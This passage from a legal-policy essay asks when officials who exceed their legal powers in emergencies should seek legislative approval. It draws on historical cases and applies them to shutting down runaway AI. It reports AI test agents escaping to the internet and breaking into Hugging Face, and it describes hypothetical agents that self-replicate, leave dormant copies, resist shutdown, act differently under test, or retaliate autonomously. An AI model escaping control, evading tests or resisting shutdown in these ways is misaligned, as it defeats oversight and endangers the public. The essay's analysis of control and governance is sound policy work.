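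Roberts was probably right about what Congress intended. But the majority's rule is better for most cases, because legislatures often vote on huge spending bills, and an official should not be able to claim that something in one of them excused a breach. The rule does have a drawback, which Roberts saw. A legislature that ratifies a breach shares the blame for it, so by finding that Congress had not ratified Endo's detention, the Court released her but also spared Congress and the President a ruling that they had violated the Constitution.

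On the same day, 18 December 1944, the Court upheld the removal itself in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The army had by then sent 108,503 people to the camps, and many had lost homes and businesses. Congress offered limited compensation for property in 1948, but it did not apologise or pay for the loss of liberty until 1988, when it gave each survivor $20,000. Courts overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 and Hirabayashi's later, after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. No official paid anything, and the act of 1942 remained law until Congress repealed it in 1976.

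The public eventually judged these officials harshly, as Gross hopes it will under his model. That took forty-six years, and by then many of the victims and most of the officials were dead.

### Truman invites Congress to overrule him

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. No statute gave him this power. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in labour disputes when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, but decided against it. The act instead let the President seek a court order delaying a strike for eighty days. Truman did not seek one, partly because the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that.

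Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day and wrote again on 21 April. He said that Congress could reject what he had done, and he promised to abide by its decision. But the seizure could continue without action by Congress, which neither approved nor ended it.

Locke might have counted Congress's silence as consent, but the Supreme Court did not. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black held that the President had tried to make law, which only Congress could do. Justice Jackson, whose concurring opinion later became more influential than Black's, accepted that congressional inaction may sometimes leave a president room to act. But he thought it did not help Truman, because Congress had already laid down other ways to deal with such disputes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had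 only kept the mills running until Congress could decide, and had immediately told Congress so.

Vinson had a point, since Truman was more candid with Congress than most presidents who have exceeded their powers. But Truman's offer wrongly left it to Congress to stop the seizure. Congress finds it easy to do nothing, especially when a vote would anger either the unions or the steel companies. An official who really wants a legislature's judgment should arrange for his measure to lapse unless the legislature acts, as Roosevelt's first closure of the banks would have done.

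Truman returned the mills at once. He asked Congress for the power to seize them lawfully, and it refused. The workers then went on strike for fifty-three days. The companies and workers lost money, and some military production suffered, but the disaster Truman had predicted did not happen. His claim that he had no choice looks weaker than it did in April, though he could not have known how the strike would turn out. The ruling left presidents with less power than they had claimed. As Goitein reads it, a president may disregard a statute only if Congress had no constitutional authority to pass it.

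### What if the legislature finds out from a newspaper?

In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it a crime to conduct this kind of surveillance without a court order. Bush's lawyers argued that the Constitution gave him the power anyway, and later added that Congress had granted it when it authorised force against al-Qaeda.

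The administration briefed a handful of congressional leaders but forbade them to discuss the programme, even with their own staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the activities, let alone endorse them, and kept a copy in a safe. Officials can later cite such briefings as proof that they informed the legislature, even though a legislator who cannot consult a lawyer or tell his colleagues has no practical way to object.

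People inside the government did more to restrain the programme. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to certify that it was lawful. Bush renewed it without him, then agreed to changes after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. The public first learned of the warrantless surveillance on 16 December 2005, when *The New York Times* reported it after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed the report the next day and defended the programme as legal.

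Customers sued the telephone companies that had helped with the surveillance. In July 2008 Congress passed an act of indemnity for the companies as part of a wider surveillance law. A court had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request that described the surveillance as lawful and authorised by the President. The judge could reject the certificate only if it lacked substantial evidence, and could examine the evidence in secret. This left the courts a little more to decide than Governor Eyre's conclusive certificates had, but the companies did not have to prove that they had believed the request was legal. Judges dismissed dozens of lawsuits under the act.

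The indemnity can be defended because a telephone company cannot easily check what the President tells it about national security, and it would be unfair to ruin a company for trusting him. But the customers had no good alternative to suing the companies. Suits against the government ran into secrecy and sovereign immunity. In 2010 one judge ordered the government to pay two lawyers about $20,400 each for unlawful surveillance, but an appeal court reversed the award in 2012. Nobody prosecuted the officials responsible. Nor was there any reward for a company that refused to help, as Qwest reportedly did when the agency wanted its customers' call records.

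The same law of 2008 allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including their communications with Americans. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. Congress renewed this power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Congress had learned of an illegal programme from the press, then protected the companies that took part and made much of the surveillance lawful for the future. An official could reasonably conclude from this that secrecy had done the government very little harm.

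### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 the Danish Prime Minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill every mink in the country, roughly 15 million animals. A mutated form of the coronavirus had spread from mink to people, and health officials feared it might make vaccines less effective. The law allowed the government to order the killing of infected herds and those nearby, but not healthy herds elsewhere.

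Police telephoned farmers using a script that presented the order as binding. Within days, after questions about the order's legal basis, the government conceded that it had none for healthy herds. The minister of agriculture, Mogens Jensen, apologised and resigned on 18 November. The government had hoped to pass a bill immediately, but skipping the usual delays required the support of three-quarters of the members, and the opposition refused. Parliament passed the law on 21 December. By then, farmers and the authorities had killed nearly all the mink, and the health authorities thought the dangerous strain had probably died out.

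The new law provided a legal basis for the cull and banned mink farming until the end of 2021. In January the parties agreed to pay the industry up to 18.8 billion kroner, about $3 billion, in compensation. Farmers lost their herds and often their livelihoods, but taxpayers covered most of the financial loss, much sooner than in the American cases.

After giving its approval, Parliament set up a commission of inquiry, which reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading. The commission did not find that she had known the order was illegal. Her text messages from the period might have helped to settle the question, but her phone had deleted them automatically. The commission also criticised several senior officials, and the head of the Prime Minister's office later received a formal warning.

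A parliamentary majority reprimanded Frederiksen in July 2022 but would not take the first step towards impeaching her, though it could have. In 2021 an impeachment court had sentenced a former immigration minister to sixty days in prison for illegally separating young married asylum seekers. One of the parties that supported Frederiksen's government then demanded an early election. In that election, on 1 November 2022, her party won its best result in two decades, and she remained Prime Minister.

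Denmark comes closest to the sequence Gross recommends, with a public breach, an admission, legislative approval of the policy, an investigation and an election. An important difference is that Frederiksen said she had not known she was breaking the law. The officials had to answer for negligence. We also cannot tell whether voters forgave her for the mink cull or preferred her on other issues. But the inquiry shows that a legislature can approve a measure and still find out who broke the law, which Britain's Parliament made little effort to do in 1780.

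### Can a legislature's refusal change anything?

Sometimes a legislature refuses approval after the government has already committed the country. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, a large bank about to collapse. To make the deal possible, it guaranteed up to 109 billion francs, of which 100 billion protected the central bank's loans to Credit Suisse and 9 billion covered losses UBS might suffer.

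The Swiss government had a stronger legal basis than the others in this section. The constitution allows emergency ordinances, and the law lets a delegation of six members of parliament approve urgent spending commitments, which it did that same day. The government then had to ask the full parliament for approval. In April the National Council, the lower house, rejected the credits twice, the second time by 103 votes to 71. The guarantees already bound the state, so members could register their anger without risking a bank's collapse.

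UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023, and taxpayers lost nothing. But during the rescue the financial regulator had written off about 16 billion francs of one type of Credit Suisse bond. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the write-off had no valid legal basis, and the regulator appealed. The bondholders' lawsuit has so far been a more serious check on the rescue than the vote in parliament.

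In Pakistan, the lack of approval eventually mattered a great deal. General Pervez Musharraf seized power in a coup in 1999. The Supreme Court upheld the coup in 2000, and in 2003 parliament amended the constitution to validate what he had done. On 3 November 2007, as the Supreme Court was about to decide whether he could remain President while leading the army, he declared an emergency, suspended the constitution and removed dozens of judges. He then issued an order declaring his own measures valid.

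The parliament elected in February 2008 did not ratify this emergency, and Musharraf resigned that August to avoid impeachment. In 2009 the Supreme Court, to which the dismissed judges had returned, ruled that the emergency had been unconstitutional. In 2013 the government of Nawaz Sharif, whom Musharraf had overthrown in 1999, charged him with high treason. A special court sentenced him to death in his absence in December 2019. A higher court annulled the proceedings a month later, and he died in Dubai in February 2023. The Supreme Court restored the conviction in January 2024.

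Prosecutors charged Musharraf over the six-week emergency but not over the coup that put him in power for almost nine years. The obvious difference is that parliament had ratified the coup. His case suggests that ratification is valuable to an official and can encourage him to exceed his authority again. It is hard to call the trial a victory for public judgment, since his old enemy started it and the army helped him leave the country.

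In 2010 parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from validating high treason. But in November 2025 it approved an amendment giving officers of the highest military rank lifelong immunity from prosecution. This protects those officers more reliably than the hope of being forgiven afterwards, but it is much more dangerous for everyone else.

### What patterns do these cases support?

| Case | Legal defect | Who disclosed it | What the legislature did | Who bore the cost | Power that remained |
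|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closure, 1933 | Wartime law used in peace | The President | Ratified it and widened the law | Depositors | Peacetime emergency power |
| Japanese American removal, 1942 | No clear statute; discrimination | The President, in a public order | Passed a law to enforce it | Those removed; taxpayers much later | Enforcement law until 1976 |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | No statute | The President | Nothing | Companies and workers | None |
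| Surveillance, 2001 | No court orders | The press | Protected companies and changed the law | People under surveillance | Warrantless collection aimed at foreigners abroad |
| Mink cull, 2020 | No power over healthy herds | The government, after questions | Passed a law, then investigated | Farmers, then taxpayers | Temporary ban on mink farming |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Disputed use of emergency powers | The government | One house refused, without effect | Bondholders | Emergency powers unchanged |
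| Pakistan, 2007 | Suspended the constitution | Musharraf, in a proclamation | Did not ratify it | Judges and detainees; Musharraf lost office | None from the emergency |
| Tariffs, 2025 | Statute did not cover tariffs | The President | Has not ratified them | Importers and customers | Other tariff laws |

The table lists well-known cases chosen to show different outcomes, so it does not indicate how often legislatures approve breaches or how often approval goes badly. It also leaves out breaches that officials decided against or kept secret.

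Even so, very few governments in the table admitted that they had exceeded their powers. Most acted in public but claimed to have the power they were using. Only Denmark's government soon admitted that it had none, and it described this as a mistake. If this is typical, legislatures will rarely face the honest lawbreaker Gross has in mind, and will usually face an official who says he obeyed the law but would welcome a statute to remove any doubt.

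That request can turn a single breach into a lasting power. In 1933 and 2008, Congress each time used a single statute to deal with the past and change the law for the future. Members who wanted to settle an urgent problem therefore also had to accept a permanent change, or at least one that later Congresses kept renewing. Denmark's temporary ban shows that a legislature can instead approve what happened, let any new power expire and debate a permanent law separately.

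Whether victims receive compensation seems to depend heavily on their political influence. Danish mink farmers had a compensation agreement within three months, while Japanese Americans waited decades for payment for their imprisonment. The comparison is rough, because the two groups lost very different things and the countries differ. But it fits what happened in Jamaica, where hardly any of the victims could vote for the Assembly that cancelled their claims.

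Refusal to ratify had the most effect where someone other than the legislature could enforce the law. A court returned the steel mills after Congress did nothing about them, and a court is now ordering refunds of the tariffs, which Congress has not ratified. The Swiss lower house voted no, but its vote achieved less than Congress's inaction in either case. An official has little reason to fear a hostile vote he expects to be able to ignore, so the threat of refusal restrains him only if a court, a successor or his own subordinates will act on it.

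## Which laws might an official have to break to stop an AI catastrophe?

Denmark's government could lawfully kill infected mink but not healthy ones. An official trying to stop dangerous AI could also have legal authority to deal with only part of the problem. Suppose an American company loses control of a group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents copy themselves onto servers in the United States, Britain and a third country. The servers belong to several commercial cloud companies, which rent out computing power. An official has good evidence that the agents will disrupt hospitals and power supplies within hours. The American company says the agents are harmless and that its engineers will have stopped them by morning.

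Something like the first half of this has happened. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then disclosed the incident, so the government never had to overrule a company that denied the danger.

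### What could an American official lawfully do?

The official can start by asking for help, which requires no legal power. Cloud companies can remove intruders from their own machines, and their contracts usually let them suspend a customer who endangers others. AI companies often cooperate too. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model at the government's request, though under protest. But a cloud company that cuts off a customer risks a lawsuit if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so it may want an order first.

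Perez finds that no federal statute gives anyone a general power to order an AI system shut down, and that state AI laws require companies to report or assess risks but do not let officials stop a running system. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of advanced models and ruled out using that scheme to require government permission. An official who wanted to shut down a system would therefore have to adapt a law that Congress passed for another purpose.

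The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one candidate. It lets the President put government orders first and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). A government lawyer could argue that this includes taking computing power away from the agents. The wording is broad enough to support that argument, but presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the Supreme Court has become suspicious of sweeping claims based on vague statutes. Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so a later order would require another extension.

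The President might cut off a whole data centre under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets him close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. His lawyers would have to argue that a data centre is such a facility and that runaway software creates a threat of war. Roosevelt's legal argument for closing the banks in 1933 was about as weak.

A search warrant looks more promising. In 2021 a federal court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private computers in the United States without first asking their owners. A similar warrant might let the FBI delete the AI agents from American servers, and a judge can approve a warrant by telephone. But these warrants depend on a suspected crime, and the federal hacking law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. If nobody meant the AI agents to break into anything, there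 may be no crime to investigate. The company's denials could help the FBI, because an operator who has been warned and leaves its agents running starts to look as if it intends the result.

The official may also want the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. A warrant could let the official take a copy as evidence. But if the President simply ordered soldiers to take over the company's computers, he would have no better legal basis than Truman had for seizing the steel mills. Seizing the weights would do nothing about copies that the agents had already made elsewhere.

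An official who cuts the cables without any order could plead necessity when the owner sues. American courts have accepted this defence from officials who destroyed houses to stop a fire. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's highest court excused an official who had blown up a house during a fire in San Francisco. Everyone could see that fire, whereas the official who cuts the cables would have to persuade a court of the danger with technical evidence that the company disputes.

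### Is the position better in Britain?

Britain has a more useful law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy, communications or health services. The regulations can let officials confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. A senior minister can make them alone if a formal order from the King would take too long. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of the government laying them before Parliament.

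Under such regulations, officials could shut down a British data centre or seize the servers holding the weights. The operator's denial would not make the regulations unlawful, though a court could later ask whether the minister had reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency. Ministers did not use this power even for Covid-19. The power belongs to ministers, so an official who acted before a minister had signed the regulations would be trespassing and, if he disabled the servers, would probably commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

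Acting against the servers in the third country is harder for both governments. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a British Secretary of State to authorise acts abroad by the intelligence services, including interference with foreign computers from within Britain. Whoever carries out the authorised acts is then protected from liability in the United Kingdom. The authorisation works rather like an indemnity granted in advance, but it gives no protection in the country where the servers are.

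In the United States, a statute recognises that the armed forces may conduct cyber operations to defend the country when properly authorised. The President could argue that this covers runaway agents, although Congress was thinking mainly of foreign attackers. A civilian official who broke into the servers on his own initiative could not make this argument. Either country could ask the third government to act under its own law, which would avoid the problem if that government responded in time.

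| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Asking companies to stop the agents | Authorised; no power needed | Authorised; no power needed |
| Ordering the operator to shut down | Arguable, under export or defence production law | Authorised once a minister makes emergency regulations |
| Cutting off a data centre | Arguable, if the President proclaims a threat of war | Authorised under the same regulations |
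| Seizing the weights | Arguable with a warrant; plainly unlawful on the President's order alone | Authorised under the same regulations |
| Deleting agents from servers at home | Arguable with a warrant | Authorised under the same regulations |
| Disabling servers abroad | Arguable for the armed forces; plainly unlawful for a civilian acting alone | Authorised in British law if a minister approves; probably illegal where the servers are |

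Many of the measures in the American column are arguably legal, so an official in Washington would probably never have to admit to breaking the law. A lawyer could find a statute to justify almost anything on the list, as the government has already done with export law.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

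Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the summer's events, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

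The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted company, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards, and that this could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

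Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the government published neither the directive nor its evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. This supports Anthropic, but the executives may not have seen all the government's evidence. The government and Anthropic had also quarrelled before. In February, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the quarrel had influenced the directive.

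Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had built a filter that blocked the demonstrated method in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models and to share information about similar weaknesses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", but did not specify which circumstances.

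### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

No court ruled on the directive in the eighteen days it was in force, and the government has not published its legal basis, so lawyers had to guess at it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The department uses this act to send companies private letters telling them they need a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner anywhere, including those living in the United States.

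Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but how plausible depends on what the government was controlling. If it was the weights, export law fits well, because the weights are the technology itself and showing them to a foreign employee counts as an export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. If the government was controlling dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, export law could also apply, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would justify stopping those answers, but it would justify stopping all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

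Finally, the government may have treated any remote use of the model as an export. This is the weakest argument, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department could not already control it. The vote does not prove that the power was missing, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. But it does make a claim to control all foreign use look like the accommodation that Gross warns about.

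The government claimed authority throughout and admitted no breach, so it had nothing to ask Congress to ratify. Spencer Fane's account, which runs to the end of August, records no request for approval. Lincoln, by contrast, told Congress in 1861 which of his measures were legally doubtful. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials, giving them thirty days to explain what legal powers the administration meant to use against AI models, what standards it applied, which agencies decided, and how a company could challenge a decision.

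The directive is encouraging for this scenario because it shows that the American government can get a powerful system switched off within hours, even when the company thinks the government is wrong. But Anthropic complied, under threat of criminal penalties, and it still controlled the servers. An operator that has lost control of its agents cannot comply in the same way.

Export law could also hinder efforts to stop a catastrophe. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government is worried about. In the scenario, these could be the people who know how to stop the agents. An order drafted in a hurry under the wrong statute can exclude them even if a court would later uphold it.

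### What new powers have legislators proposed?

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would fill much of the gap in US law. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

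The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first restrict users or slow the system down. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

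The bill deals well with an operator who disputes the danger. The operator could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and each action ordered. The bill therefore combines advance authorisation with automatic disclosure, which the June directive lacked.

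Two details of the bill could cause trouble in the scenario. The secretary would give orders to the company whose technology was involved, and it is unclear whether that includes a cloud company that merely hosts stray copies. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no direct access to anyone's servers, so it would still rely on companies to act. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and a company in that position might argue that the exclusion protects it. The better reading is that a test is no longer controlled once the agents have reached the open internet, but Congress should say so explicitly.

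Critics think the whole idea is mistaken. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power immediately in an emergency. He also fears that companies would do what the law required and then stop competing on safety. The article reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Thierer's doubt about speed is also hard to reconcile with the June directive, which took effect the same evening. He worries too that officials would misuse the power. This objection is more serious, and the same directive gives some reason to share it.

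The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Until Congress passes something like it, an American official has only powers that are legally arguable.

British legislators have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security rules to data centres. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, but could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but the government did not.

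Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covered the peers' campaign in September. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). That is true of AI as a whole, but it does not answer the case for turning off a single dangerous system in a particular building.

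The government then took some steps in that direction. On 12 October it announced that its cyber and AI security bodies were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers the power, after very little debate, to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused.

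Miller, who works for HelmGuard, a firm that has caught its own AI agents skipping required reviews, complains in *Cyber security* that the amendment does too little. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, he said he might have to write to her. Investigating past incidents is useful, but an official with only hours to stop an incident would still depend mainly on the act of 2004.

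### How likely is the legal gap to matter?

Experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever escape human control in a dangerous way. The House of Lords Library cites findings that some of the abilities they would need are improving, but adds that nobody knows how fast these will advance or whether AI systems would use them. The legal gap matters only if such an emergency happens and the law prevents officials from dealing with it.

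Perez offers the most direct evidence on the second condition. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic, social and informational harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for AI agents.

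This suggests that the official in the scenario is more likely to lack a working way to stop the AI than a statute authorizing the stop. The finding is tentative, because language models made the judgments and had to decide whether a stop that never happened would have been possible. Everyday incidents may also be a poor guide to a catastrophe. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) supports the finding. It listed the tools that governments would need for a halt and graded how ready each one was. Most of the plans it examined depended on tools that did not yet exist even as working prototypes.

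They found no technical obstacle to controls at the data centre, such as switches that turn off its chips. They gave their lowest grade to controls built into chips or run as software, which might let officials stop one program and leave the rest running. An official who has only the data centre controls will cut off many innocent customers along with the agents. He will need more legal power than he would with more precise controls, and will harm more people who might sue.

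In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers even cruder measures. He thinks that if an AI system were deliberately resisting control, governments might have to shut down networks and then power supplies, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He warns that agents may leave dormant copies behind, so officials could not safely restore service until they had found them. Such a shutdown might last for weeks and would probably harm patients who depend on electrical equipment. Even in Britain, an emergency statute written for floods and strikes might not clearly cover it.

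Officials are more likely to need powers they don't legally have if AI agents spread across borders. Gruetzemacher expects that governments facing agents in several countries would have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. No American or British statute can give an official legal authority over a server in a country that refuses permission.

He also notes that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions, and recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Governments would have to authorise these beforehand, since nobody could sign an order in time. For slower emergencies, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended giving ministers new legal powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models, according to a summary of its report by the law firm Burges Salmon.

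The law will probably matter more as the technology for stopping AI improves. Today, even if an official had full legal authority to order an AI shut down, there might be nobody who could carry out the order. Once companies have reliable off-switches, the response to a disputed emergency will depend on who may legally order their use, and an American official might not have clear authority to do so.

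## Should that official then seek the legislature's approval, and on what terms?

Suppose the official in Washington acts that night. He orders a cloud company to cut off a data centre in Virginia, sends technicians to copy the AI company's weights without a warrant, and has them disable the servers in the third country. The agents stop. By morning the hospitals and power stations are running normally, and the AI company says its engineers had been about to fix the problem anyway.

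In the United States, the official should ask Congress for approval even though government lawyers could probably find statutes that arguably cover what he did, which would let him insist that he broke no law. Congress should approve only on terms that keep him liable until it has examined the evidence and voted.

### The case for asking

An official who asks for approval has to explain what he did and why. The public never saw the evidence for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, and it can't rely on an AI company to supply such missing evidence. Perez points out that an AI developer usually knows the most about what its model can do, designs the tests and interprets the results, but has strong financial and legal reasons to keep the model running.

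Asking the legislature for approval also returns the decision to people whom voters can remove. When the official cut off a data centre in Virginia to protect hospitals elsewhere, he imposed losses on one group to spare another. He had to choose in minutes, but nobody had elected him to make that choice.

Congress can also settle who pays the cloud company for its lost business and the company's customers for their lost service. If they sue, they may spend years arguing over whether the official, the United States or the AI company was responsible. Congress can pay them now and recover the money later from whoever was at fault.

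Jefferson saw that an official who asks for forgiveness concedes that he lacked the power to act. If the official instead claims that the Defense Production Act let him cut off a data centre, a later official can use the same argument against any company's computers, including those of a company that has merely displeased the government.

### The case against asking

Approval may encourage the next official to exceed their authority, as the Bank of England letters encouraged ministers. The problem will be worse if AI emergencies are frequent. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that emergency powers were limited in the past because emergencies were rare and ended. He thinks AI will give America's enemies a constant means of attack, so a president could claim a permanent emergency. If Congress had to consider several requests for approval a year, members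 would probably stop examining them carefully.

A successful shutdown also removes much of the proof that it was needed, because the hospitals did not fail. Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need. He also notes that people seldom report a stop that averted harm, so Congress would have few similar cases to compare. But if someone has kept a copy of the agents, investigators can run it in isolation and watch what it tries to do, an advantage that the people who judged Governor Eyre did not have. The agents might behave differently if they could tell that it was a test, but this would still be better evidence than the official's memory.

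Much of the evidence may be secret, and few members of Congress would understand it. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain and that agencies use in secret. This is a serious objection, but experts can help. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that assessing claims about a specific AI system is much easier than writing rules in advance for every system. He is writing about systems the government wants to use, but the point also applies to one it has switched off.

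Congress cannot remedy some of the consequences. If one of the foreign servers also ran a hospital's equipment and a patient died, Congress cannot undo the death. It can protect the technicians from American courts but not from prosecutors in the third country. International law generally holds a state responsible for its officials' official acts, even when they exceed their authority, so the United States would owe the other country redress however Congress voted. Declaring the operation lawful would probably worsen the dispute.

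These are mostly reasons for Congress to approve slowly and selectively. They are weaker reasons for the official not to ask, because a breach he conceals or calls lawful can also encourage the next one and leaves Congress with even less evidence.

### Could Congress still refuse?

Now suppose the government keeps the weights. It has a very capable model without the public version's filters, and its security agencies start using it to hunt for surviving copies of the agents. By the time the official asks Congress for approval, the executive can search networks and break into computers in ways nobody else in the country can.

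In 1861 Congress could hardly disown Lincoln's soldiers, but it controlled their pay. Running an AI model also takes money, for chips and electricity. However, a government that already had these could run the model for some time without a new appropriation.

Rozenshtein imagines how such an executive might act before Congress has a say. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign AI system probes the electrical grid. An American system detects it, decides to retaliate and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN. Congress can then ask questions, but it can no longer decide whether to retaliate.

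He also warns that the government could flood the public with AI-generated messages written for each reader, because American free-speech law does not limit what the government itself says. This would badly damage Gross's model, because if the executive can shape what each voter hears about the emergency, it can influence the verdict on its own conduct.

These forecasts may be too gloomy. Rozenshtein stressed how often courts defer to a president who declares an emergency, and gave Trump's tariffs as an example of the use of emergency powers. Four months later the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down. Rival companies may also have models nearly as good as the one the government took, in which case the government's advantage would not last long.

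Even so, Congress should not have to vote while the executive is using what it seized. Captain Little sent the *Flying Fish* into Boston for a court to examine. The official could similarly hand the copied weights to a federal court, which would keep them sealed and let investigators use them under supervision. This safeguard is an inference from Little's case, and it would work only if the executive gave the court every copy.

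### Who would refuse an illegal order?

A president who wants to break the law has usually needed other people's help. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) explains why those people sometimes refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, civil servants have some right to refuse them, and both can face prosecution. The paper quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a "very powerful check" on the executive.

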